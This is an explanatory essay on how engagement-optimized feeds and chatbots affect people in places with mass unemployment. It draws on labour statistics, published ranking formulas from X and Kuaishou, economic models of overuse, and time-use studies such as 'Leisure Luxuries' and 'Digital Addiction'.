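# Engagement-optimized AI products in countries with mass unemployment

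## Unemployment, free time and products built to hold attention

People around the world spend hours at a time on social media apps, short-video apps and chatbots, AI products that companies often train or tune to increase that time. Much of the research on their effects covers rich countries or the general public. Unemployed people differ in having more time to fill and less money to fill it with, and where jobs are scarce this can last for years. Do these products harm them, help them, or simply pass the time? And could companies tune the same products for a better goal than more use?

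Any answer depends on who "people without a job" are. Official statistics offer several definitions, and they differ by millions of people.

### Who counts as unemployed

Official statistics define unemployment more narrowly than not having a job. The *Quarterly Labour Force Survey* (2026) from Statistics South Africa, the national statistics office, sets out the usual test. People are unemployed if they did not work even one hour in the week the survey asks about, could have started work that week, and took active steps to find a job or start a business in the four weeks before the interview. (People who already have a start date for a job need not have searched.) The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. Both numbers exclude students, homemakers and anyone else who is not looking for work.

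A discouraged job-seeker wants a job and could start one but has stopped looking because there are no jobs nearby, none fit their skills, or they have lost hope of finding one. The official unemployment rate excludes discouraged job-seekers, so it can fall when people stop looking for work.

South Africa had 8.6 million unemployed people in the third quarter of 2026, an official unemployment rate of 33.7%, according to *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026) by the government news agency SAnews. The rate rises to 44.0% when it includes the "potential labour force", which is made up of 3.7 million discouraged job-seekers, 860,000 people who were available for work but had other reasons for not searching, and 44,000 who were searching but could not start yet.

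The two rates can also move differently. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the official rate rose from 32.7% to 33.6%, while the wider rate hardly moved, from 43.7% to 43.8%. The number of unemployed people grew by 345,000, but Statistics South Africa found only 16,000 fewer people in work. The number of discouraged job-seekers fell by 227,000, so much of the rise in unemployment was probably people starting to look for work again. The ranking of provinces also depends on the measure. In the second quarter, KwaZulu-Natal had a lower official rate than Gauteng (32.5% against 34.6%) but a much higher wider rate (47.8% against 40.5%).

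Leaving discouraged workers out of research on free time would be a mistake. They have no job and spend no time looking for one, so they may well have more empty hours than the officially unemployed. A study that recruits participants through a job centre or a job website will mostly miss them.

Measuring joblessness among young people requires a further statistic because so many of them are still studying. South Africa counts people aged 15 to 34 as youth, and their unemployment rate was 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among 15-to-24-year-olds, the rate a year earlier was 58.5%, or 69.3% on the wider measure, as Statistics South Africa's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* shows. Both figures for this younger group leave out everyone who is at school and not looking for work. The NEET rate avoids this problem because it is the share of all young people who are not in employment, education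 or training. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 36.4% among South Africa's 10.4 million people aged 15 to 24.

The worldwide figures come from an August 2026 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency. Youth unemployment was 12.4% in 2025, or 67 million people aged 15 to 24, according to a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (2026). The share of young people not in employment, education or training (NEET) was 20%, or more than 257 million people, nearly four times the number of young unemployed. Youth unemployment was highest in the Arab States (26.2%) and Northern Africa (22.6%). The NEET share had risen only slightly, from 19.7% in 2023, but *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (UN News, 2026) counts 105 countries where youth unemployment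 rose and 58 where it fell.

The NEET category covers all young people who are neither working nor studying. Some of them apply for jobs every day, so UN News goes too far in describing the group as having left the labour market entirely. Others are young women who spend the day on childcare and housework and have little spare time. NEET figures therefore overstate how many young people have long empty days and give only a rough upper limit.

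### Low official rates and idle hours

Unemployment looks modest worldwide. The ILO expected a rate of about 4.9% for 2026, or 186 million people, according to Lennon's *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*. Many very poor countries have rates around that level or below it because of the one-hour rule, which counts anyone who did an hour's work for pay or profit in the past week as employed. The rule covers informal work, meaning jobs and small businesses that are unregistered and mostly outside social protection. About 2.1 billion people work informally, including nearly nine in ten young workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

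In Nigeria, the clearest example, official unemployment fell from 33.3% at the end of 2020 to 4.1% at the start of 2023 without a jobs boom. The World Bank's *Nigeria’s dichotomy* explains that the old headline figure counted people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week as unemployed, while the new survey counts people as employed if they worked at least one hour. The new survey also has better sampling and leaves farmers who grow food only for their own household out of the labour force, and the 2020 figure dates from the pandemic. By the international definition, Nigeria's rate was in single digits throughout the years before 2018. It was still low in the second quarter of 2024, at 4.3%, according to the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA.

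Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics' *NLFS FAQ* (2023) defines "profit" broadly, to include payment in kind, the proceeds of barter and pay that goes to another member of the household. Only 11.8% of employed Nigerians worked mainly for a wage in early 2023. The World Bank also found that unemployment was, if anything, more common in richer households. A family has to be able to afford to support someone who searches for a job full time. A poor person without a wage sells airtime or vegetables by the road, which counts as employment.

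Some of these workers are idle for much of the day. STEG, a research programme on economic growth in poor countries, describes a project on small firms in western Kenya where the owner may be able to serve the day's customers in a few hours and spend much of the remaining time waiting. This is the idea behind the project's economic model, not yet a measured finding. A shopkeeper waiting for customers with a phone in hand is an obvious user of a video app, but would not be counted as unemployed.

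Economists call it job rationing when many people willing to work at the going wage cannot find jobs. It is hard to see in surveys because people without a wage job take up something else. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) measured it experimentally by giving month-long outside jobs to 24% of the labour force in local labour markets in India. If everyone who wanted work already had it, removing these workers should have left employers short and pushed wages up. In the busy farming months, wages did rise immediately, and local employment fell. In the lean months, wages did not change. Total local employment did not change either, because people who had been unable to find jobs took the vacated ones. The economists concluded that rationing kept more than a quarter of the available labour out of wage work in those months. At least 24% of lean-season self-employment among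 casual workers existed only because they could not find a job.

The result comes from rural India, where work follows the harvest. The size of the job shortage will differ in a South African township, but the reasoning applies there better than the estimate does. Where jobs are rationed, a person who puts down the phone and searches harder may well find work, but it may be a job that somebody else would otherwise have had. Lost search time can therefore seriously harm one person's prospects while barely changing a country's employment rate.

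### What AI may do to the number of jobs

Mass unemployment in South Africa and North Africa is much older than today's AI, but AI has changed the outlook. In May 2025 the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute published an index of how far generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, could take over the tasks in each occupation. A quarter of jobs worldwide had some exposure, from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). The underlying paper, *Generative AI and jobs*, put 3.3% of world employment in the highest exposure category and concluded that most exposed jobs would change rather than vanish. These shares are more likely too low than too high, because the index rated the technology of early 2025 and AI systems have become much more capable since.

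The ILO's August 2026 report applies the idea to young people. Of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29, 6.1% are in the most exposed occupations, chiefly clerical and administrative ones. If a tenth of these exposed jobs disappeared, about 5.6 million young workers would have to change occupation, become unemployed or leave the labour force, most of them in high-income countries. That is a small number beside 257 million, but the losses would fall on the office, sales and administrative jobs in which school-leavers have usually started work, and which were already shrinking. Sukti Dasgupta, who directs the ILO's employment department, told reporters it was too soon to say whether AI had caused any of the recent rise in youth unemployment, but added that "the coincidence is quite real" (Millard, 2026, *World youth unemployment rate rose last year*).

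AI could affect the same person twice, first by removing an entry-level job and then by filling the hours that job would have taken. For now, the job loss is mainly a prospect for richer countries, but engagement-optimized products can reach anyone with a phone and a data connection.

### The products

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the videos, posts or other items each user sees. It typically takes a large pool of items, estimates how the user would respond to each one (for example, by watching to the end or replying), and puts the highest-scoring items on top. The resulting stream on a social media or short-video app is called the feed. Users do not have to search or choose a channel, and the feed usually has no end.

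Conversational AI means chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to produce fitting replies. Some are general assistants, which people use for homework, advice or drafting job applications. Others are companion chatbots, which companies sell for friendship, romance or emotional support.

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as watch time, clicks, replies, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimization is training or tuning a product to increase these measurements. A company can do this directly, for example by training a recommender system to predict watch time and ranking videos by the prediction. It can also give two versions of a chatbot to two groups of users and keep the version that more people come back to. This selection can favor a version that keeps people up late even if nobody at the company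 intends that. An extra hour of watch time also counts the same whether the user loved it or had meant to stop before it began.

### The worry, and the case against it

The worry about these products and people without work rests on four claims:

1. Companies tune the products to increase use.
2. People with more free hours use them more.
3. High use worsens people's mood or gets in the way of their search for work.
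4. The same products, tuned for a different goal, would leave these people better off.

Researchers can test each of these claims separately, and each could be false while the others are true. Engineering papers and company documents can show what goal a product is trained for. Phone logs and time diaries can show whether people use it more when they lose work, though they might do the same with any cheap pastime, such as television, whatever its makers had tuned it for. Harm is the hardest to establish, because unemployment itself lowers people's mood, and low mood may lead them to use their phones more. If heavy users (those on social media for more than five hours a day, unless a study draws the line elsewhere) turn out to be unhappier, we still don't know which came first. To test whether a different tuning is better, somebody has to build it and compare it with the existing one. The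 comparison has to measure how users' lives are going some months later, or their reflective preferences, meaning what they endorse after thinking about it, rather than clicks.

A defender of the products can accept the first two claims and still argue that the products help unemployed people. People with little money have few ways to spend an afternoon, and most of these, such as taking a bus into town or sitting in a café, cost more than a feed. For the price of some mobile data, a phone offers comedy, football, music, contact with friends who have moved away and news of who is hiring. A chatbot will explain a form or improve a CV at any hour, and it will talk to someone nobody else has talked to that day. Some people also earn money from the same apps by selling goods or making videos. On this view, high use among the unemployed is to be expected of a good, inexpensive product, and making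 it less absorbing would take something away from people who already have less than others. Job rationing strengthens the argument, because an hour of video does not keep someone from a job if there are no vacancies within reach.

Much then depends on what people would otherwise do with the time. Someone who would have spent the evening on job applications loses more by watching video than someone whom every employer within a bus ride has already turned down. The defence also assumes that people use the products about as much as they want to. When users say they meant to stop sooner or wish they used an app less, high use is much weaker evidence that the app is good for them.

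## How recommender systems are trained to maximize use

What a feed is trained to do partly determines whether people watch it for about as long as they want to. Most companies keep their training goals secret. In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major social media platform to publish its ranking formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* X has released newer code since. Engineers at Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video app, have also described their methods in some detail.

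### From a pool of posts to a feed

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take too much computation, so the software starts by gathering a pool of candidates. In X's 2025 code, the pool is about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some are from accounts the user follows. The software finds the rest, from other accounts, by modelling what the user has been interested in. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that look unsafe.

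Machine-learning models then predict how the user would respond to each post. X's current code makes about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code. These predictions include the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link or block its author, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it.

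The next step is to combine the predictions into one score. In its documentation, X describes the score as a weighted combination of the predictions, and Kuaishou has used the same form:

score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + w3·p3 + ...

Each p is a predicted probability (or a predicted number of seconds), and each w is a weight for how much that response counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the weight of a reply to 5. Each second a user spends looking at a post now adds 0.004, and a report to the moderators has a weight of −234.

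If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it, and would look at it for 20 seconds, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the post's score, the chance of a reply adds 0.10 and the viewing time adds 0.08, for a total of 0.23. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report the post would subtract 0.234, slightly more than the whole score.

Because the terms are added together, a high chance of one response can make up for almost no chance of another. Li and Gao argue that this favors posts that people react to without thinking. They count a reply as a sign of thought, though people also reply when they are angry. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up 33% of responses to tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility ones. In their simulation of the 2023 ranking, changing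 the weights did not remove the advantage that low-credibility tweets got from quick reactions.

The app makes a few adjustments to the scores, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. X, for example, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of the second and later posts by the same author. The app records whether the user watches, likes or scrolls past each post, and the company trains its prediction models on the new records.

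Outsiders can check only part of X's recommender system. Bekavac and Mayer found that its 2025 code depends in 13 places on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

### A job-interview lesson against a prank clip

Suppose a short-video app can show a user either a three-minute lesson on job interviews or a 20-second prank next. It scores each video by adding the probability that the user watches to the end to 0.02 times the expected watch time in seconds. The numbers are invented.

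| | Chance of finishing | Expected watch time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview lesson | 8% | 20 seconds | 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48 |
| Prank clip | 70% | 22 seconds | 0.70 + 0.44 = 1.14 |

The prank video scores much higher than the lesson, although both hold the average viewer for about the same time. Most people swipe away from the lesson within seconds and a few watch all of it, while most people finish the prank and some let it play twice. The few who finish the lesson may have an interview that week and gain far more from it than anybody gains from a prank, but the formula doesn't include that benefit.

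The formula scores lessons and pranks the same way. For a user who has been watching interview advice all week, the models might predict a 40% chance of finishing the lesson and 78 seconds of watch time, so it would score 1.96 and come first. Users lose out when they would be glad to have seen the lesson but tend to swipe past such videos when tired. Each prank they finish goes into the training data and makes the system more likely to show them another.

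A video also affects whether someone keeps using the app afterwards. Someone who has just seen the prank will probably watch another clip, while someone who has finished the lesson may close the app and practise some answers. A score for the next video alone leaves out this difference. A system that learns from longer-run use would include it, and might recommend the lesson less often as a result.

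### Training for return visits

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained Kuaishou's feed to bring people back sooner. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward over time. Here, the action is to set the weights on eight predictions, including watch time, likes, comments and follows, each time a user's app requests more videos. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. The software earns more reward the sooner the user returns to the app. Because that reward arrives hours later and depends on much besides the feed, the engineers also reward watch time and interactions along the way.

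In such a system, the weights in the formula can differ between users, or between morning and night for the same user, instead of being fixed by an engineer. Kuaishou also trained the software separately for highly active and less active users because their habits differ so much.

The engineers compared this with an older method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and next-day return was 0.053% higher. These changes are tiny, but Kuaishou's engineers value them. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to viewers' long-run ties with particular creators. The method raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly return by 0.021%, and the paper calls even a 0.02% gain in return highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

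Kuaishou has since replaced the separate steps with a single model that generates the list of videos directly. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says this raised time in the app by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives gains of 0.467% and 0.741% for the next version. For somebody who spends two hours a day on Kuaishou Lite, 1.24% is about a minute and a half. Nobody would notice one such gain, but a company can keep adding them for years. All of these figures are averages across Kuaishou's users, so they don't show whether people without jobs respond more strongly.

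### Why more use can leave people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a company that cares only about its users' welfare, and not about advertising income, can still be wrong to treat more watching as a sign of better videos, even though people choose what they watch. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

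The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to stop only when the item does not appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, and its benefit is the model's measure of the user's true welfare.

Four numbers determine how a session goes:

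- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- m is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then adds another m/(1 − m), which bring no value but still cost W each. This gives

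items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·m/(1 − m)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the app and both numbers are zero. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items.

| Moreishness (m) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
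| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column. As the feed gets more moreish, use nearly doubles while the benefit to the user falls, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the feed that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit. But if the company finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer (a higher q), people watch more and also gain more. The company cannot tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

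Joblessness would lower W in this model. If someone's free hours are worth half as much because they have little else to do, W is 0.5. At a moreishness of 0.9, this person also views 19 items but gets a net benefit of 10.5 instead of 1. That supports the defence of these products, since less is lost by staying too long. But a person with a low W also tolerates a more moreish feed before quitting, and their session can grow to 40 items before the benefit reaches zero, against 20 for the busier person. A company that tuned the feed separately for people with very empty days, and aimed for the longest sessions, would give them the most moreish version.

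In the model, people correctly judge how much they will get out of a visit. In reality, people who underestimate how long they will stay may keep coming back at a net loss. Finding out how often this happens would require data.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can compare the posts a ranking selects with the posts users say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page to hide them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet author's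 emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
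| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But users said they only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they considered the ranked feed's political tweets worse than the chronological feed's. This is evidence that engagement ranking departs from stated preferences, though the gap is modest.

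Stated preferences also have problems. When the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The participants came from a website for paid online tasks, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also covered only one point in time, and X has since replaced the ranking model. But Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study with a similar result. It compared the two X feeds of 715 users with the values they had described in a survey, and found that the algorithmic feed was more likely to boost posts at odds with a user's values. Neither study reports separate results for unemployed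 people. Both also concern an app where arguments are a large part of the content, so the gap may well be different for someone who spends the afternoon on comedy and football clips.

### The platforms' reply

Companies answer that use is a sign of value, especially when it lasts. Cai and colleagues write that return visits reflect user satisfaction, and the *OneRec Technical Report* treats a seven-day measure of continued use as a crucial indicator of users' experience. The model of the two selves partly supports this view. In that model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning the next day is better evidence of what a person values than continuing to scroll.

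Return visits are weaker evidence that people like a feed when they have little else to do, because they may return to one they don't much like for lack of an alternative. People also open apps out of habit or because of a notification. Kuaishou's system rewards watch time as well as return visits.

Companies also build quality into the score. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses videos for push notifications, and explains that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, so its engineers look at what people do after the click. A proper viewing adds 2 points to a video's score and a like or share adds 1, while a very short viewing subtracts 2, a dislike 5 and a report 10. X's code has penalties for muting, blocking and reporting, and reserves a slot in the feed for an occasional survey. Some ranking models elsewhere use survey answers about whether people intend to come back,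 according to a review of earlier work in a Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

These measures probably reduce clickbait and spam, but they do much less about overuse. Someone who enjoys eighty clips in a row and then regrets the evening hasn't disliked any of them, and the system counts each one as a proper viewing. Platforms could detect this regret by surveying users about the whole evening and not just the last video. But as Milli and colleagues point out, platforms rarely have such answers, so most ranking still relies on behavior.

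### AI-generated and shallow videos

The spread of AI-generated video tests how well engagement ranking filters out what people don't want. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users that gives creators its own AI video tool. AI-generated videos made up about 30% of the content in one of the platform's channels between June 2024 and May 2025.

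Viewers liked the AI-generated videos less than similar human-made ones. The share who stayed past the platform's minimum watch time was 7.6 percentage points lower, and the share who watched to the end was 2.7 points lower. Creators who used the tool made up for this by posting more, and got about as many total views as similar creators who did not use it. The ranking system showed AI-generated videos to fewer people than similar human-made ones, and when more of them arrived, each new one typically got a smaller audience. Viewers watched about as much of each video on the channel as before.

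A formula based on how much people watch pushed down videos that they did not care to watch, which counts in the platforms' favor. But it protects viewers from AI-generated videos only while they skip them. If newer tools produce clips that people watch to the end, the same formula will promote them. Kleinberg and colleagues described a party host who could engineer every chip to make guests eat more. A feed that only selects from uploaded videos falls short of that, but one that generates its own videos and tests them on viewers would come close.

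The evidence that recommender systems favor shallow content, an older complaint, is weaker than it first looks. In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade about 150,000 short videos on a seven-level scale, from those that mainly amuse or stir feelings to those that teach a general principle. They then ran 13 recommender systems on the collection. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average depth of the recommended videos was between 6.7 and 7.6, depending on the system, compared with 6.6 for videos picked at random.

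In Deng and colleagues' tests, the recommenders picked shallow videos about as often as random selection would have from a collection that was mostly shallow. They describe this as a consistent preference for shallow videos, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. They tested academic systems on one week of data from 10,000 users, not any company's live feed, and counted videos without enough usable speech as zero.

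Years of ranking by engagement may be why the collection was so shallow, since creators tend to make what gets views. A test that picks from today's videos cannot detect this effect. Depth is also a poor measure of value, because after a day of rejected job applications, someone may benefit more from a good joke than from a lecture on finance.

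## Why free time raises the use of these products

Losing a job tends to make people watch feeds for longer, and the increase is bigger for some products than for others. A simple model of how people choose between watching and doing something else gives one reason for both.

Suppose that scrolling is worth a per hour when a person starts, and that each hour of it lowers the value of the next by b, as the feed gets stale. After t hours, another hour is worth a − b·t. The person stops when this has fallen to w, the value of an hour spent on the best alternative:

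a − b·t = w, so t = (a − w)/b

For someone with a job, the alternative may be paid overtime or needed sleep. Losing the job usually lowers w. If w falls by 2, use rises by 2/b, which is 2 hours when b = 1 and 4 hours when b = 0.5. The table compares two products that people with jobs use equally.

| Product | a | b | Hours a day with a job (w = 4) | Hours a day without one (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
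| Goes stale quickly | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

A product that stays interesting for longer gains the most from people without jobs, even if it is no more popular than its rival among people with jobs. Films and football matches end, but a recommender system can keep a viewer interested by finding something new whenever interest in the last thing wears off.

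Here, having little else to do lengthens people's sessions, because they weigh each additional hour against what else they could do with it. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, it made people tolerate a worse feed but did not lengthen their sessions.

Poveda (2026), in *Time allocation inequality*, applies a similar model to short video and compares it with about 25,000 survey responses from full-time workers in South Korea. An hour is worth more to people on higher wages, so they should spend less of it on their phones. Better-paid workers did spend a slightly smaller share of their phone time on leisure. The average share was 26%, and workers paid twice as much had a share about 1.7 percentage points lower. Poveda left out people without jobs, for whom the value of an hour should fall furthest.

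### Leisure luxuries

*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021) examines how people divide up extra free time. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks, and concentrates on men aged 21 to 30, excluding full-time students under 25. Its measure of leisure includes television, recreational computing, socializing and hobbies, plus any sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day. Recreational computing means video games, browsing, social media and leisure time on smartphones.

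A leisure Engel curve relates the time people spend on one pastime to their total leisure, just as an ordinary Engel curve relates spending on a good to income. The elasticity is the percentage by which time on the pastime rises when total leisure rises by 1%. A pastime with an elasticity above 1 is a leisure luxury, meaning that it takes a growing share of leisure as total leisure rises.

In the economists' model, each pastime has its own number η, which is higher the more slowly it goes stale, much like a low b. When the value of a person's time falls by 1%, time on the pastime rises by η percent. Total leisure rises by the average η of all pastimes, weighted by how much of the person's leisure each one takes up. This gives

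elasticity of a pastime = its η / average η

so the luxuries are the pastimes that go stale more slowly than average.

Most men don't play games on a given day, so a one-day diary doesn't reliably show a person's habits. Aguiar and colleagues therefore averaged the diaries of 6,780 young men into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period. Some groups had more leisure than others, partly because the Great Recession hit some states and industries harder. The method assumes that groups with more leisure don't also happen to like games more.

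| Pastime | Elasticity for men aged 21–30 |
|---|---|
| Recreational computing | 2.48 |
| Video games only | 2.42 |
| Television and films | 1.19 |
| Other leisure | 0.97 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care | 0.76 |
| Socializing | 0.46 |

With 10% more leisure, a young man would spend about 25% more time on recreational computing but only 5% more on seeing people. Young women and older men and women would spend about 14% to 18% more time on recreational computing.

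The figures for young men are less certain than they look. Allowing for average differences between industries lowered the elasticity to 1.53 for computing and 1.37 for games, largely because one of the "industries" consists mostly of men who had not worked for at least a year. These men had a great deal of leisure and spent an unusually large share of it on computers. Long joblessness may lead to gaming, or men who were already keen on games may be more likely to be out of work for long periods. The lower estimate for games has a standard error of 0.48, so it is consistent with games not being a luxury. Other specifications give higher estimates. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues' *Online Appendix for “Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men”* (2021) includes one that puts gaming at 2.95.

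### More free time or better games?

Between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017, young men's recreational computing rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours a week, while their total leisure rose by only 2.3 hours. The increase in computing could have come from more free time or from better games and social media. Economists can separate the two effects with an Engel curve, which here relates time spent on recreational computing to total leisure time. Extra free time moves a person along the curve, while a better product shifts the curve up.

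Aguiar and colleagues used time spent on sleep, meals and personal care as a measure of free time that better technology had not affected. This time rose by 6.7%. Computing time is about 3.3 times as responsive to extra free time, so extra free time alone should have raised it by 6.7 × 3.3 = 22%. It actually rose by 60%, which leaves 38 percentage points for better technology. More free time thus explains a little over a third of the increase. (These percentages are differences in logarithms. In ordinary terms, the rise in computing from 3.3 to 6.1 hours is about 85%.)

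That split depends on which activities are used as the yardstick. Another American survey found no increase in sleep over a similar period, so the rise in sleep recorded in the diaries may only reflect how people fill them in. When the economists used all other leisure as the yardstick instead, better technology explained nearly all of the increase in computing. The method also counts any general change in taste as better technology, so it would count a fashion for gaming as an improvement in games. But free time can't explain all of the increase on either yardstick, because young men's computing rose by more than their total leisure did, and they cut back on television.

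### The effect on hours of work

Better games make free time more valuable, so a job has to pay more to be worth taking. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that better computer leisure raised young men's reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they would accept a job, by 2.5%. This should affect work as much as a 2.5% pay cut would. Earlier research suggests that hours worked fall by about 0.86% for each 1% cut in pay, so young men would work 2.2% less, or some 50 minutes a week.

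Young men's working hours fell by 4.5%. Better computer leisure could explain nearly half of that fall, and nearly three-quarters of the gap between their decline and that of men aged 31 to 55. Its estimated effect on working hours was 0.8% for young women and about zero for older people.

The 2.2% has a standard error of 0.9, and other reasonable values for two of the model's parameters give estimates from 1.5% to 5.2%. It measures how much less young men would want to work. Their hours would fall by that full amount only if employers would have hired them at the going wage. Young men's working hours fell by about 10% from 2007 to 2010, around the Great Recession, and using the same method, the economists attribute only about a tenth of that drop to better computer leisure.

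### Checking the estimate against men without jobs

If the elasticity is right, it should roughly predict how much men without jobs play. A draft of *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2018) gives gaming hours by employment status, and its men without jobs include those who were not looking for one. The table starts from the gaming hours of employed men and applies an elasticity of 2, so the prediction for 2004–2007 is 1.8 × (87.0/57.6)² = 4.1 hours.

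| Hours a week, men aged 21–30 | 2004–2007 | 2012–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure, employed | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Leisure, not employed | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| Gaming, employed | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Gaming, not employed: predicted | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Gaming, not employed: recorded | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The predictions are close, though too high for the first period and too low for the second. The published elasticity of 2.42 would predict 4.9 and 6.3 hours, both too high. The recorded hours imply an elasticity of about 1.6 in the first period and 2.2 in the second. This checks consistency but is not an independent test, because the estimate also used most of these diaries. It also compares different men, when ideally it would follow the same men before and after they lost a job.

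Even with an elasticity above 2, games fill less of the extra time than television does. In 2004–2007, men without jobs had 29 more hours of leisure a week than employed men, and spent 12 of these on television and fewer than 2 on games. So a large part of the effect of joblessness is that people watch more television, whether or not a recommender system is involved. By 2012–2015, television still took about 40% of the extra leisure, but recreational computing's share had grown from 8% to 24%. Aguiar and colleagues report that young men without jobs spent 12 hours a week on recreational computing in 2014–2017, more than they spent socializing.

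### Self-control problems and habit

Many people go on for longer than they had planned, though this section has so far assumed that the user stops at the right moment. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much longer in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each installed an app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tested two treatments, each on a randomly chosen part of the group.

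The first was a bonus, paid for three weeks, of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the bonus ended, these people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. This suggests that habit plays a part, since without it use should have bounced back as soon as the money stopped.

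The second treatment let people set daily time limits for their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, some participants could extend it at once, others had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Nobody was paid to use the limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, probably because they expected to overuse their phones without it. The control group slightly underestimated its future use, predicting about 4% less than it went on to record.

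Both forces fit into the stopping model. Let g be the extra pull of the feed in the moment, which the user would not endorse beforehand, and let each hour of usual daily use raise the appeal of scrolling by h. Once habits have settled,

t = (a + g − w)/(b − h)

provided that h is smaller than b. Habit works like a lower b, so it increases the effect of job loss as well as the effect of temptation. With b = 1 and h = 0.5, a fall of 2 in w raises use by 2 hours at first and by 4 in the end.

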